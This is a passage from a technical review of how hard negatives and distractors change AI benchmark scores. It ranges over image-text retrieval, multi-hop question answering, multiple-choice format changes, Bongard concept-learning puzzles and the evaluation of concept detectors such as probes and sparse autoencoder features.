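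The gap was still 6 to 9 points when Beňová and colleagues kept only negatives that both people and o3 had judged to be wrong answers, so mistakes in judging the retrieved items don't explain it. But the gap shrinks as the negatives come from further down the models' lists. It was 11 to 19 points with only the top three results and 8 to 15 with the top five, and lists longer than ten would probably reduce it further. "Accuracy on retrieved negatives" therefore means little unless the length of the list is also given.

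#### How many random negatives equal ten hard ones?

Adding more negatives can also make a test harder. The correct item beat all ten wrong results retrieved by the other models for 41–74% of the SVO-Probes queries. Beňová and colleagues needed between 209 and 431 random items to bring the models down to the same level, so one retrieved negative had roughly the same effect as 20 to 40 random ones.

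Random negatives add so little partly because they repeat one another. On average, the models scored the correct item above a single random one about 98.7% of the time. If failures were independent, the correct item would beat all 50 random items for about 52% of queries, but it actually did so for 67–87%. The failures were concentrated in a minority of queries where the model had already ranked the correct item badly, so further random items mostly added failures on those same queries.

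#### Why SugarCrepe reverses the order

The handcrafted negatives were harder on SugarCrepe. The averages in the table understate the difference because each photograph has five correct captions, and the model succeeds if any of them beats the negative. When the model had to score the original caption above the negative made from it, accuracy on the handcrafted negatives was 69–80%, 8 to 16 points lower than on other models' wrong results.

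One possible reason is that SugarCrepe already excludes altered captions that a text-only model could reject. Another is that its negatives are closer to the correct answer, since an altered caption shares nearly all its words with the original. A negative in SVO-Probes is a separate photograph whose description differs by one word, but the people, background and light may all be different. The retrieved captions were written for other photographs and may be wrong in several ways. Beňová and colleagues caution that the two benchmarks differ in too many respects to single out a cause.

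Scores also depend on which element the negative changes. On SVO-Probes, the models were right 87–94% of the time when the object was different and 80–89% when the verb was. On SugarCrepe, they scored 85–92% on changes to objects but 64–79% on changes to relations. Changing the object in more of the negatives can therefore make a benchmark easier, even if every negative is still a minimal edit.

#### Does passing the test predict anything?

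Beňová and colleagues detected no association, for any model, between passing a query on handcrafted negatives and finding the correct item in the whole collection, although people usually take a good score on such negatives as a sign that a model will do well in use. A model passed a query if it scored the correct item above all the handcrafted negatives. Its top result from the whole collection was right for 52–91% of the queries it passed and 53–86% of those it failed.

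That is weaker than finding that no association exists. Each model failed only 14 to 35 queries. Suppose a model fails 25 of 100 queries, and its top result is right about three quarters of the time both for those 25 and for the other 75. The difference between the two groups then has a standard error of 10 points, so a real difference of 15 points would usually go undetected.

The comparison between models is just as uncertain because it covers only six, but one pair stands out. FLAVA and SigLIP2 both scored about 86% on SVO-Probes as a whole, but when they had to find a caption for a photograph, SigLIP2's first choice was right for 78 of 100 photographs and FLAVA's for 62. The handcrafted negatives did not separate two models that differed considerably on the task the test was supposed to predict.

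### False trails in the source text

When a test offers no options and the system has to find the answer in a text, wrong answers can be planted in the text. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, did this with HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. One question asks how many people can fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. One paragraph names the arena, another gives its capacity, and eight more are padding.

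Bhuiya and colleagues changed one detail of the question, in this case from home games to playoff games, and had GPT-4 write two paragraphs answering the changed version. In these false paragraphs, the team plays its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, which holds 4,500 people. The researchers replaced some of the padding with them, so the text got no longer, and kept the original question in the test. People who tried the test had no difficulty finding the right answer.

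GPT-3.5's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 77 to 53, and Llama-2-70B's fell from 68 to 53. With four false paragraphs instead of two, GPT-4 lost 14 points. GPT-4 had written the misleading text, as in the summaries experiment, but a preference for its own style can't be the main explanation here, because scores also fell for models from other companies.

Bhuiya and colleagues also tested an older method of misleading models, which adds paragraphs that share many words with the question. This method had worked well against earlier systems trained on HotpotQA, but it did not lower the scores of the three language models they tried it on, and two improved by about a point. Distractors that nearly answered the question lowered the same three models' scores by between 12 and 20 points. For most of the models, the loss was also larger when the false paragraphs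 formed a complete chain than when they were unconnected. Llama-2-13B, for instance, lost 15 points with a complete chain and 7 with unconnected paragraphs. GPT-3.5 was the exception, losing about 24 points either way.

### Tests that change the task

Other methods make multiple-choice tests harder without bringing the wrong answers any closer to the right one. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, replaced one randomly chosen option in each question with "None of the above". With four options, the correct answer disappears in a quarter of the questions, and "None of the above" becomes correct. In the remaining questions a wrong answer disappears, and the new option takes its place. (They left unchanged the questions that ask for the best of several acceptable answers, since removing the best one would only make the second best correct.)

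The average score of 18 models fell from 70.8% to 58.5%. Individual losses ranged from 7 to 20 points and were no smaller for larger models. Models could previously choose the most plausible option, but now they also have to decide whether any option is right. None of the fall comes from wrong answers being closer to the right one. Averaging over questions with and without a correct option can hide where the losses occur. If a 12-point loss on four-option questions came entirely from the quarter without a correct option, accuracy on that quarter would have dropped by 48 points.

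Reasoning seems to reduce the drop. Elhady and colleagues also let the models write out their reasoning on a smaller group of benchmarks. Two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length, lost only 2 to 2.5 points there, although GPT-4o still lost 4.

A year later, the same kind of change had little effect on leading models. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions from exams such as the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Replacing the correct answer with "None of the above" lowered their scores by less than 2.5 points. The questions differ from those in *WiCkeD*, but the result suggests that much of the earlier fall was due to the models of the time.

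Liu and colleagues built a harder test called LogiHard. It turns the four original options into numbered statements and offers new options such as "either I or III is correct" or "II is not correct". Several of these may be true, and the model has to select them all. Models scored 5–38% on these questions, compared with 52–74% on difficult questions in the ordinary format. Thirty graduate-level volunteers answered the same 30 questions in both formats, and their accuracy fell only from 84% to 79.5%.

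The fall in the models' scores is not a direct comparison, because the ordinary and transformed sets contained different questions. Guessing is also much less likely to succeed in the new format, since six options with any number correct allow 63 possible selections. Most importantly, the new format requires the separate skill of combining judgements about individual statements. The models were right on 31% of transformed questions with one correct option and 12% of those with more. In 58% of their responses, they stopped after finding one or two correct options although their reasoning had identified others. When Liu and colleagues sorted 408 failures by cause, 21% involved a misjudgement of the original statements and 90% involved mistakes in combining the judgements, with some involving both. LogiHard is therefore evidence about whether models list every valid combination, but it provides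 little evidence about whether they can tell a right answer from a similar wrong one.

### Models that reason before answering

Except for LogiHard, most of these experiments used models that answer without much intermediate reasoning. More recent models will probably be less easily misled, since they can compare the options one by one.

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, used the same 30 correct answers throughout and varied the number and kind of wrong answers. Models had to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of Korean sentences. The other sentences came either from an easy pool or from a full pool that also included more complex ones. Each faulty sentence appeared in 1,000 random lists for every combination of list length and pool.

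| Model | 4 options, easy pool | 4 options, full pool | 100 options, easy pool | 100 options, full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% | 97.3% | 98.1% | 71.7% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 99.8% | 81.2% | 71.4% | 14.0% |

Harder negatives lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by about 1 point in a list of four and by 13 points in a list of 100. Extending the list with easy negatives lowered it by only 1 point. As with the photographs, adding more wrong answers had little effect on a strong model by itself, but it increased the effect of making them harder. Lee and Son also added irrelevant text to the prompts, which barely changed the Gemini models' scores, so prompt length is unlikely to be the main cause. Weaker models began to choose partly by position. EXAONE picked 64% of its answers from the first 20 places in the list of 100.

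In this study, though, "harder" means that the full pool contains longer sentences, with more clauses and more constructions that people often misspell. These sentences are no closer in meaning to the faulty sentence. The experiment shows that a reasoning model's score still depends on the wrong answers offered, but not how far the score would fall if they were closer in meaning.

Evidence on closeness comes mainly from tests that add misleading material to the question or its context. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that reasoning models became less accurate and wrote longer chains of reasoning as this material became more similar to the question. The paper interprets this as the models mistaking similar material for useful information. *DAGGER* (2026) found that the most disruptive additions to mathematical word problems were quantities belonging to a related person or thing. Reasoning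 models were less affected than standard ones, but still lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as much text per problem. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that models lost about 12 points when graduate economics problems contained a red herring that left the answer unchanged, whether or not they reasoned by default.

Merely irrelevant material lowers accuracy much less. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most models kept their accuracy on a four-step deduction when the prompt included 32 irrelevant rules, and several did so with 128. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, dropping to 65% with 64 rules. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 distractors to logic problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode fell from 92.4% to 89.8%, and the smaller Qwen3.5-27B fell from 97.2% to 87.9%.

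Closeness doesn't always matter, however. The visual puzzles in *Mind's Eye* (2026) include one wrong option that resembles the correct answer, and multimodal models chose it no more often than the other wrong options. The resemblance may not have misled them, or they may often have been guessing, like the small models that Haj Ahmed and Grissom tested on proverbs, which chose close and distant wrong options almost equally often.

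Making wrong answers more similar to the correct one may also stop lowering scores past some point. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) compared distractors that were nearly identical to the correct item, distractors of the same type, and a mixture of types, with 200 items per combination of conditions. Scores were 18 to 47 points higher with the mixture than with the other two kinds. Scores with nearly identical and same-type distractors differed by about 4 and 6 points, and neither difference was statistically significant.

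## Do systems that learn a concept from examples learn the right one?

In most of the tests so far, a question or caption specifies what the system should look for. In a Bongard problem, the system has to work that out from examples, so the negatives help define the concept as well as test whether the system has learned it.

Mikhail Bongard, a Russian computer scientist, published a hundred visual puzzles in a 1970 book. Each shows six pictures that follow an unstated rule and six that break it, as in *Bongard-OpenWorld*, but the solver has to state the rule in words instead of classifying a new image.

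Any set of positive examples fits many rules. *BONGARD-LOGO* (Nie, Yu and colleagues, 2020) points out that an equilateral triangle can stand for "equilateral triangle" or "convex shape", and that only the other images can settle which. Suppose all six positives are equilateral triangles. If the negatives are stars and crescents, "convex", "triangle" and "equilateral triangle" all fit. Adding a square to the negatives eliminates "convex", and adding a long thin triangle eliminates "triangle". If the negatives were only stars and crescents but one of the positives were a circle, only "convex" would be left. The description of a single drawing can also depend on the other images. In one of the paper's examples, the same figure has four straight lines if a line continues through a crossing, but six if crossings divide it.

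### Three ways of choosing the negatives

Nie and colleagues used short drawing programs to generate 12,000 problems. In the free-form problems, the concept is a particular sequence of strokes, and some negatives differ from it by one command, such as a zigzag in place of a straight line. In the basic problems, the concept is usually a pair of shapes, such as a fan and a trapezoid, and the negatives show other pairs. The abstract problems use 25 attributes, including convexity and symmetry. A zigzag edge determines the answer in the free-form problems but is irrelevant in the others, so a solver can't decide in advance which details to ignore.

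*Bongard-HOI* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) adapts the puzzle to photographs of people doing things with objects. If the concept is riding a bicycle, the negative examples show people doing something else with a bicycle, such as pushing it, so recognising bicycles doesn't help a system tell them from the positive examples.

For *Bongard-OpenWorld*, Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite each concept as ten sentences that kept only part of it, and annotators searched the web for matching pictures. The team also added distracting content to the positives. To make the final question harder, they chose the candidate positive farthest from the average of the positive examples, as measured by the image encoder CLIP.

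In all three benchmarks the system has to classify a new image, with chance at 50%.

| Problems | How the negatives differ | People | Best learning system in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bongard-LOGO, free-form | strokes, sometimes only one | 92% | 66% |
| Bongard-LOGO, basic | another pair of shapes | 99% | 73% |
| Bongard-LOGO, abstract | lack the attribute | 91% | 64–65% |
| Bongard-HOI | same object, different action | 91% | 56% |
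| Bongard-OpenWorld | keep part of the concept | 91% | 64% |

The human scores for Bongard-LOGO come from six people who studied the instructions carefully. Six others who skimmed them scored only 71% on the abstract problems, so part of the human advantage may come from knowing what kind of rule to expect. For Bongard-HOI, Jiang and colleagues showed each test problem to three people, discarded the 2.5% that all three got wrong, and calculated human accuracy on the rest. Including the discarded problems would have lowered it to about 89%.

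Jiang and colleagues' work on the photographs also shows that a contrast can be too close for people to learn from. Petting a cat and scratching a cat look the same in a still picture, so they merged the two actions. They also had to distinguish three stages of eating a banana, because annotators tended to label what was about to happen. However, the table doesn't give human scores for both close and distant negatives of the same concept, so it doesn't show whether people learn better from close contrasts.

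Low machine scores can come from errors in recognising the pictures rather than from poor reasoning. Jiang and colleagues also built a solver around a detector trained on every action and object in the benchmark. It lists the action-object pairs in the positive examples, removes any that also appear in the negative ones, and takes the most common remaining pair as the rule. This method works if the detections are right, so its score of 62% points mainly to detection errors.

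Later systems have done better on Bongard-HOI, but not much better on Bongard-OpenWorld. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) tested five fairly small open models. When asked directly for a rule and then for a classification, the models averaged 60–69% on Bongard-HOI and 59–69% on Bongard-OpenWorld. When a separate search program found the rule, they averaged 69–78% and 59–68%. Stronger models might do considerably better.

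Mistakes in the examples may explain part of the difference between the benchmarks. One Bongard-OpenWorld problem is about living rooms with wooden floors, but its positive examples include a staircase and a dining area. A learner that must fit every example therefore has to choose a rule other than the intended one. Wüst and colleagues suggest that direct prompting handles such errors better because it produces looser rules.

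### Carrying a surfboard, or holding something?

The search program in that study first uses a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to list objects, properties and actions that seem relevant to the examples. The model then describes every image in those terms. Finally, the program combines the terms into logical rules and keeps the one that classifies the most examples correctly.

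One Bongard-HOI concept is "carry surfboard". The positives show people carrying surfboards, and the negatives show people surfing or standing near surfboards. The system returned a rule that accepts any picture of someone holding something, both from 12 examples and from 20. According to the paper's appendix, this rule fits every example. The main text gives 96% for the set of 20, which can't come from a single set because 19 out of 20 would be 95%. A smaller model produced "holding or walking", which also leaves out the surfboard.

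The table shows why the examples permit this. Its last column is a kind of picture that the problem lacks.

| Rule | Carrying a surfboard (positive) | Surfing | Standing beside a surfboard | Carrying a ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a surfboard | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| Someone is holding something | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Someone is holding a surfboard | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

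Every negative image in Bongard-HOI shows the same object as the positives. If a system learns "holding" instead of "holding a surfboard", a negative can contradict that rule only by accident, for instance if someone standing beside a surfboard is holding a drink. The new image to classify comes from the same pool, so the system can still get a perfect score.

The fault arguably lies with the learner. All the positives contain a surfboard, but the system left it out because of how it breaks ties. When several rules fit equally well, the system picks the most probable one, multiplying the probabilities of a rule's parts to get its total. Adding "surfboard" to "holding" multiplies the total by the probability of choosing that object from the list, which is below 1, so the system picks the shorter rule. It also gives less weight to terms that occur in the negatives. A term found in all six positives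 and no negatives has a weight of 1 before scaling, but "surfboard", if it appears in all 12 pictures, has a weight of (6/6) × (6/12) = 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues' solver would have avoided the mistake, because it considers only action-object pairs and so could never return "holding something". People also prefer some rules that fit the examples over others. When Jiang and colleagues used pictures of people eating carrots as examples of "hold carrot", their human testers became confused, because people tend to notice the most salient action. A system meant to learn what people mean needs similar preferences.

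But a preference for specific rules would fail on other problems. If the intended concept were "holding something" and the positives all happened to show surfboards, the specific rule would be wrong. It might also include the sand and the sea. The surfboards appear on both sides of the problem, so they don't help separate the two groups. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* that a solution to the original puzzles is any rule that completely separates the positives from the negatives, and there may be several. By that standard, "someone is holding something" solves the problem.

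Wüst and colleagues blame the scarcity of hard negatives and the ambiguity of some concepts, and the result with more examples supports them. Given 100 pictures, the system returned "holding a surfboard or standing with a surfboard". Every picture that fits this rule also fits "holding or standing", which is shorter and would have been chosen in a tie. The longer rule must therefore have classified more examples correctly, and because it is narrower, it can only have done so by rejecting more negatives. Some of the added negatives must have had descriptions, accurate or not, in which someone was holding something or standing, but not with a surfboard. These negatives served the same purpose as the missing ladder example. The new rule still isn't quite "carry surfboard", since it accepts a person who is merely standing with one.

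The examples are mostly at fault here, but in other cases the learner clearly is. For the concept "candles and birthday cake", a directly prompted model proposed "contains candle or candles", even though one of the negative examples contained candles. In a set of computer-generated scenes, the concept was a small metal cube and a small metal sphere. The search found a rule that accepts a scene if it contains a red object or lacks a gold metal cylinder, but not both. This rule fitted only 19 of the 20 examples, although the intended one fitted all 20. When Wüst and colleagues removed "red" and "gold" from the available terms, accuracy on new images rose by 13 points.

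Keeping the surfboard examples but asking about a picture of someone carrying a ladder would test whether the system prefers the same rules as people when the examples leave several open. A system that accepted the ladder would not have contradicted any of the examples. The result would be worth knowing, but preferring the same rules as people is a different ability from using the examples to eliminate rules.

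Instructions can supply some of those preferences. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) gives models labelled pictures of animals and asks about a new one. The simplest prompt only labels the pictures. Other versions add that a single hidden rule explains every label, or that each animal has a shape, a texture and a pattern. Naming these three attributes rules out a great many possibilities, such as the animal's position, before the model has looked at any examples. (The title refers to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's puzzle about a linguist who hears the word "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past and can't tell from that alone whether it means the rabbit, a part of it or something else.)

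### Stating the rule and using it

Asking for the rule in words would have exposed the missing surfboard. Systems usually score much lower when they have to state the rule than when they choose from a list, and part of the difference comes from which wrong answers are on the list. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) gave vision-language models Bongard's original hundred puzzles. The models had to either state the rule for each side or pick the correct pair of rules from a list. The wrong options were solutions to other puzzles from the same collection.

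| Model | Stated the rules | Picked from 100 pairs | Picked from 10 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |

The drawings and the correct answers were the same throughout. Guessing explains little of o1's rise from 57 to 91, since guessing would get only ten puzzles right even with the short list. A list of ten contains fewer rules that could be mistaken for the right one.

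The same study also reversed the task by giving models the rule and asking which side each drawing belonged to. No model classified all 12 drawings correctly for more than 30 puzzles. o1 solved 44 puzzles in at least two of three attempts, but only 14 of those were puzzles where it also classified every drawing correctly and included the right rule when asked to brainstorm. This suggests that models can name a rule without being able to apply it, but requiring all 12 answers to be right exaggerates the problem. A model that classified 90% of individual drawings correctly, with independent errors, would get all 12 right for only 28% of puzzles.

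Langenfeld and colleagues scored individual drawings instead. Given the rule and ten labelled drawings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified 83.5% of new drawings correctly, and GPT-4o classified 77.5% correctly. Claude stated the right rule for 44 of 99 puzzles, and GPT-4o did so for 24. In a combined system, Claude proposed several rules and then tested them, partly by writing programs that measured the drawings. This system solved 51 puzzles, while the average person in the earlier study solved 47. Swapping the positives and negatives hardly changed either model's classification accuracy, so memorised solutions are unlikely to fully explain it.

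The widest gap comes from newer puzzles with better negatives. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) generated 108,797 problems from scenes of simple shapes. For a rule with two conditions, such as "more outlined than filled shapes, and the filled shapes above the outlined ones", the close negatives satisfy one condition and break the other, so neither condition alone separates the groups. The surfboard problem lacked this protection. The generator also rejects a problem if a simple count of objects or colours separates the groups perfectly.

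On problems that combined two conditions in new ways, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol picked the right rule from a list 84% of the time but stated it correctly only 5% of the time. On the other problems, the figures were 69% and 21%. Picking the rule is easier partly because a model can check each option against the pictures without thinking of the rule first.

The 5% figure may be too low. A small language model judged the explanations by comparing them with the intended rule, so it would probably have marked a different rule as wrong even if that rule also fitted all 12 pictures. Xu and colleagues report that this judge agreed with people on 94% of a sample of 400. But if only about 5% of explanations were correct, a judge that rejected all of them would agree with people about 95% of the time.

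On the new combinations, GPT-6 Sol both stated the rule correctly and chose correctly for 4.6% of problems. It therefore chose correctly in about 87% of the cases where it had stated the rule correctly, barely above its overall rate of 84%. The difference should be much larger if both answers depended on discovering the rule. Either the judge made many mistakes, or the model often chose without relying on the rule.

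GPT-6 Sol understood the rules once it had them in words. Xu and colleagues asked it to write programs that draw new positive and negative scenes for a given rule. On the new combinations, 83% of the scenes were correct, even with every program that failed to run counted as zero. Finding the rule was harder, both for GPT-6 Sol and for a much smaller model that Xu and colleagues trained on such problems. On familiar rules, 79% of the smaller model's scenes were correct when it received the intended rule, but only 39% when it had to rely on its own statement of the rule.

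People also find it harder to state rules than to use them. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, the 20 participants stated the right rules for about 47 of 99 puzzles on average, and the best participant for 68. In the photographic benchmarks, people classify about 91% of new images correctly. The puzzles differ, so this gap is only suggestive. Bongard-LOGO provides clearer evidence, because people classified 92% of its free-form shapes correctly even though the shapes have no names and would be hard to describe. A system's failure to state a rule is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the concept.

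Even a correct statement of the rule isn't conclusive, because, as Langenfeld and colleagues point out, a model may claim to separate spirals from other shapes while its answers depend on something else. The judge's instructions in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) show how a test can miss this. The judge receives the new image, the possible classes, the explanation and the predicted class, but not the examples the model was supposed to learn from. It can therefore assess whether the explanation suits the new image, but not whether the rule fits the examples.

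A program avoids this difficulty because the rule that people read is the same one that classifies the images. That is how Wüst and colleagues noticed that the surfboard was missing from the rule. With an ordinary model, a tester would have to ask for the rule and then check it against new pictures, such as people carrying ladders, that the most similar rules would classify differently.

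## Can concept detectors tell a concept from its topic?

A tester who doesn't trust a model's statement of its rule can look for the concept inside the model instead. At each layer, a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called the token's activation. A concept detector uses these activations to score how strongly a text expresses a concept. It can fail in the same way as the surfboard rule. For example, a detector for mentions of JSON may respond to any text about programming.

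The simplest detector is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, with weights fitted to labelled examples. A similar method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples and measures how far a new activation points in the resulting direction. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers treat each entry, or feature, as a candidate concept, and a language model usually labels it after reading texts that activate it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take an activation as input and answer questions about it.

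### Hard negatives from other senses of a word

*AxBench* compares concept detectors on 500 concepts at each of four sites (two layers in each of two Gemma models). The concepts are labels of autoencoder features. GPT-4o-mini writes the positive examples by working the concept into its answers to instructions. The random negative examples are Gemma's ordinary answers to a mixture of instructions and are the same for every concept.

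To make hard negatives, GPT-4o-mini lists words related to the concept and keeps those with several meanings. It then picks a meaning that the concept doesn't cover and writes a response that uses the word in that sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, it could use "bridge" in a response about the card game.

Such a text shares a word with the concept but little of its meaning, like the passages about rose-coloured lipstick in *DIVER*. A detector that responds to the word "bridge" would wrongly accept a text of this kind, but a detector that responds to anything about San Francisco would correctly reject it. This method is therefore better at separating a concept from its vocabulary than from its topic.

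| Detector | Mean AUC over the four sites |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Language model that reads the text | 0.929 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 |
| Word counts, without activations | 0.914 |
| Autoencoder feature whose label is the concept | 0.695 |

The word-count classifier has no access to the model's internals, yet it comes within 0.03 of the best detector. *AxBench* attributes its success to statistical biases in text written by language models. Two such biases follow from how the data were made. First, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the random negatives, so any difference in style between the two models is a cue. Second, genre is a cue, because the positives for a programming concept answer programming instructions, while only about 15% of the random negatives do.

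The probe and difference-in-means learn from training data with the same two biases and no hard negatives, so they could have learned the same cues. Their high averages don't rule this out. In the ten-concept subset discussed below, about 12% of the negatives are hard. If the share is similar across all 500 concepts, a detector that separated every random negative from the positives but did no better than chance on the hard ones would score 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.94, the same as the best method in the table.

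The two autoencoder rows differ only in how the feature was chosen. Taking the feature whose label is the concept gives 0.695, while searching the whole dictionary for the feature that best separates the labelled training texts gives 0.917. Part of the difference comes from poor labels, which *AxBench* describes as skewed towards individual tokens. But the search uses only easy negatives, so it could just as easily pick a feature for the topic. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which builds its dictionary by dividing activations into regions, chooses a region for each concept in the same way. It reports 0.937 at one of the four sites, where the best autoencoder feature scores 0.911 and word counts score 0.931.

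*AxBench* also tests how well each direction steers the model. It adds the direction to Gemma's activations while Gemma writes, and a language model grades the result from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The linear probe, almost the best detector, scores 0.098, while asking for the concept in the prompt scores 0.894. A poor steering score doesn't show why a direction failed. The direction may have picked up style or topic, or it may capture something the model represents but doesn't use to choose words.

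### What the combined score hides

Balasubramanian and Feizi reported results on the hard negatives separately for ten of these concepts. They compared an autoencoder feature, an activation oracle and their own system, HARP, in which a GPT-4o-mini agent builds a detector for each concept. The agent writes 25 minimal-pair sentences, takes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and scores a text by its highest-scoring token.

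| Detector | All negatives | Hard negatives only | Random negatives only (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.897 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 | 0.893 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.704 | 0.693 | 0.705 |

The combined AUC in the last column is a weighted average of the other two columns. Each concept has 36 random negatives and about five hard ones (48 hard negatives in all), and the column is approximate because the number of hard negatives varies. HARP and the oracle are practically tied on random negatives. HARP leads by 0.10 on hard negatives, but by only 0.015 on the combined AUC.

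#### How much can 48 texts show?

When a concept has five hard negatives, moving one of them from scoring below all the positives to scoring above them all lowers that concept's AUC by 0.2 and the average over ten concepts by 0.02. The gap between HARP and the oracle is equivalent to five such changes.

By the usual approximation, the standard error of the AUC on one concept with 36 positives and five hard negatives is about 0.10 for the oracle and 0.07 for HARP. Averaging over ten concepts reduces these to about 0.03 and 0.02. If the two sets of errors were independent, the 95% range for the gap would be roughly 0.03 to 0.17, but both detectors scored the same texts, which probably narrows it somewhat. HARP is probably better on these ten concepts, though by how much is unclear. The range for concepts in general would be wider if the gap varies from one concept to another. The autoencoder's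 drop of about 0.01 is far too small to interpret, so it isn't evidence that the feature avoids surface cues. The autoencoder is also weak at telling the concept from unrelated text, where its AUC is 0.70.

#### Why the oracle might fall further

Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that the oracle relies partly on surface cues, but a difference in inputs could also explain their result. The oracle received the average of the activations of all tokens in the response, while HARP and the autoencoder used the highest-scoring token. A response about programming may mention JSON only once or twice. In an average over a hundred tokens, those mentions nearly disappear and the general subject remains. Giving the oracle single tokens, or HARP the average, would show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

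HARP's minimal pairs are another possible reason. Suppose that an activation is the sum of a part for the topic, a part for the concept and random noise. Subtracting the average of unrelated texts leaves both the topic and the concept in the direction. Subtracting the average of texts on the same topic cancels the topic and leaves only the concept. Let the topic's part be three times as long as the concept's and at right angles to it, and let the noise have a standard deviation of half the concept's length in every direction. The two directions then give these scores:

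| Direction learned from | AUC, random negatives | AUC, same-topic negatives | AUC with 12% same-topic negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated negatives | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Minimal pairs | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

In this simplified case, the combined score favours the wrong detector. The direction that includes the topic does better on random negatives because the topic is a strong signal there. Real activations are messier. HARP and the oracle also differ in several ways at once, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the minimal pairs.

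It is also unclear what kind of similarity these 48 texts test. Balasubramanian and Feizi describe them as related in topic but avoiding the concept, like the data-structure code in the JSON example. But the procedure in *AxBench* should produce texts that use a related word in a different sense. The full label of the JSON concept is "references to JSON objects and their properties in programming contexts", so the word might be "properties" and the hard negative might be about houses for sale. A detector that responds to programming in general would wrongly flag the code but correctly reject the text about houses. To find out whether the oracle confuses a concept with its topic, someone would first have to sort the texts by hand.

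### Topic and vocabulary inside probes

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a probe's output back to autoencoder features in earlier layers. For a probe that separates positive from negative sentiment, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active on positive and negative texts. The paper concludes that this feature detects the domain of the text rather than its sentiment. The probe must also use other features, since one that is active on both kinds of text can't separate them by itself. But part of the probe's score reflects whether a text is of the kind that expresses sentiment at all, and the probe could do well on that part alone if it were tested against recipes or weather reports.

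*Structured but Silent* (2026) measured how much accuracy probes lose when a query's wording is misleading. It trained probes to predict what a query requires of a system, divided into its source, the transformation needed and its effect on the world. A prediction was correct only if all three parts were right. On the main test, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94% and a word-count classifier scored 83%. On 220 queries with deceptive surface cues, the probes fell to 60% and the word-count classifier to 39%. Two stronger text classifiers did no better than the word-count classifier.

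The probes' lead doubled from 11 to 22 points, which is good evidence that the activations contain something beyond the words. But the probes still lost 34 points, which is a large drop. Either they had relied to some extent on the same cues, or the deceptive queries were also harder in other ways. Testing people on both sets would help show which explanation is right.

Probe accuracy also depends on the kind of concept. In *PoolBench* (2026), probes on three models were nearly perfect on concepts such as register (how formal a text is) and on concepts whose characteristic words appear often in the text, but close to chance on the hardest syntactic concepts. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made no difference, so the failures aren't due to the probe being too simple. Word counts could also detect most of the concepts that probes detect well.

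Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, raise the same doubt about features that seem to respond to reasoning. They argue on theoretical grounds that the pressure to use few features favours simple, stable correlates of a behaviour over the behaviour itself, which varies a lot. A feature that seems to detect reasoning might therefore respond to phrases typical of reasoning instead. They propose testing a feature by injecting tokens into other text to see whether they are enough to activate it, and by using a language model to help find counterexamples. The texts with injected tokens serve as negatives that contain the cue without the concept, much like the children running in the field.

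### Scoring a written explanation

The tests so far check a detector against a fixed concept. With autoencoder features, researchers often start with a feature instead and need to know whether a written explanation of it is right. They usually have a language model predict from the explanation where the feature is active. In detection scoring, the model judges whether anything in a snippet of text fits the explanation. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a snippet fit. In simulation, it predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

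Chen examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, for 500 random features of the small language model GPT-2. Each positive snippet consists of 17 tokens cut out around the point where the feature is most active, so in 91% of them the peak falls on the ninth token, at the centre, and is marked. In the negatives, the software always marks the same few positions, almost never the ninth. The rule that checks only the centre token therefore beat the language models by 0.979 to 0.838.

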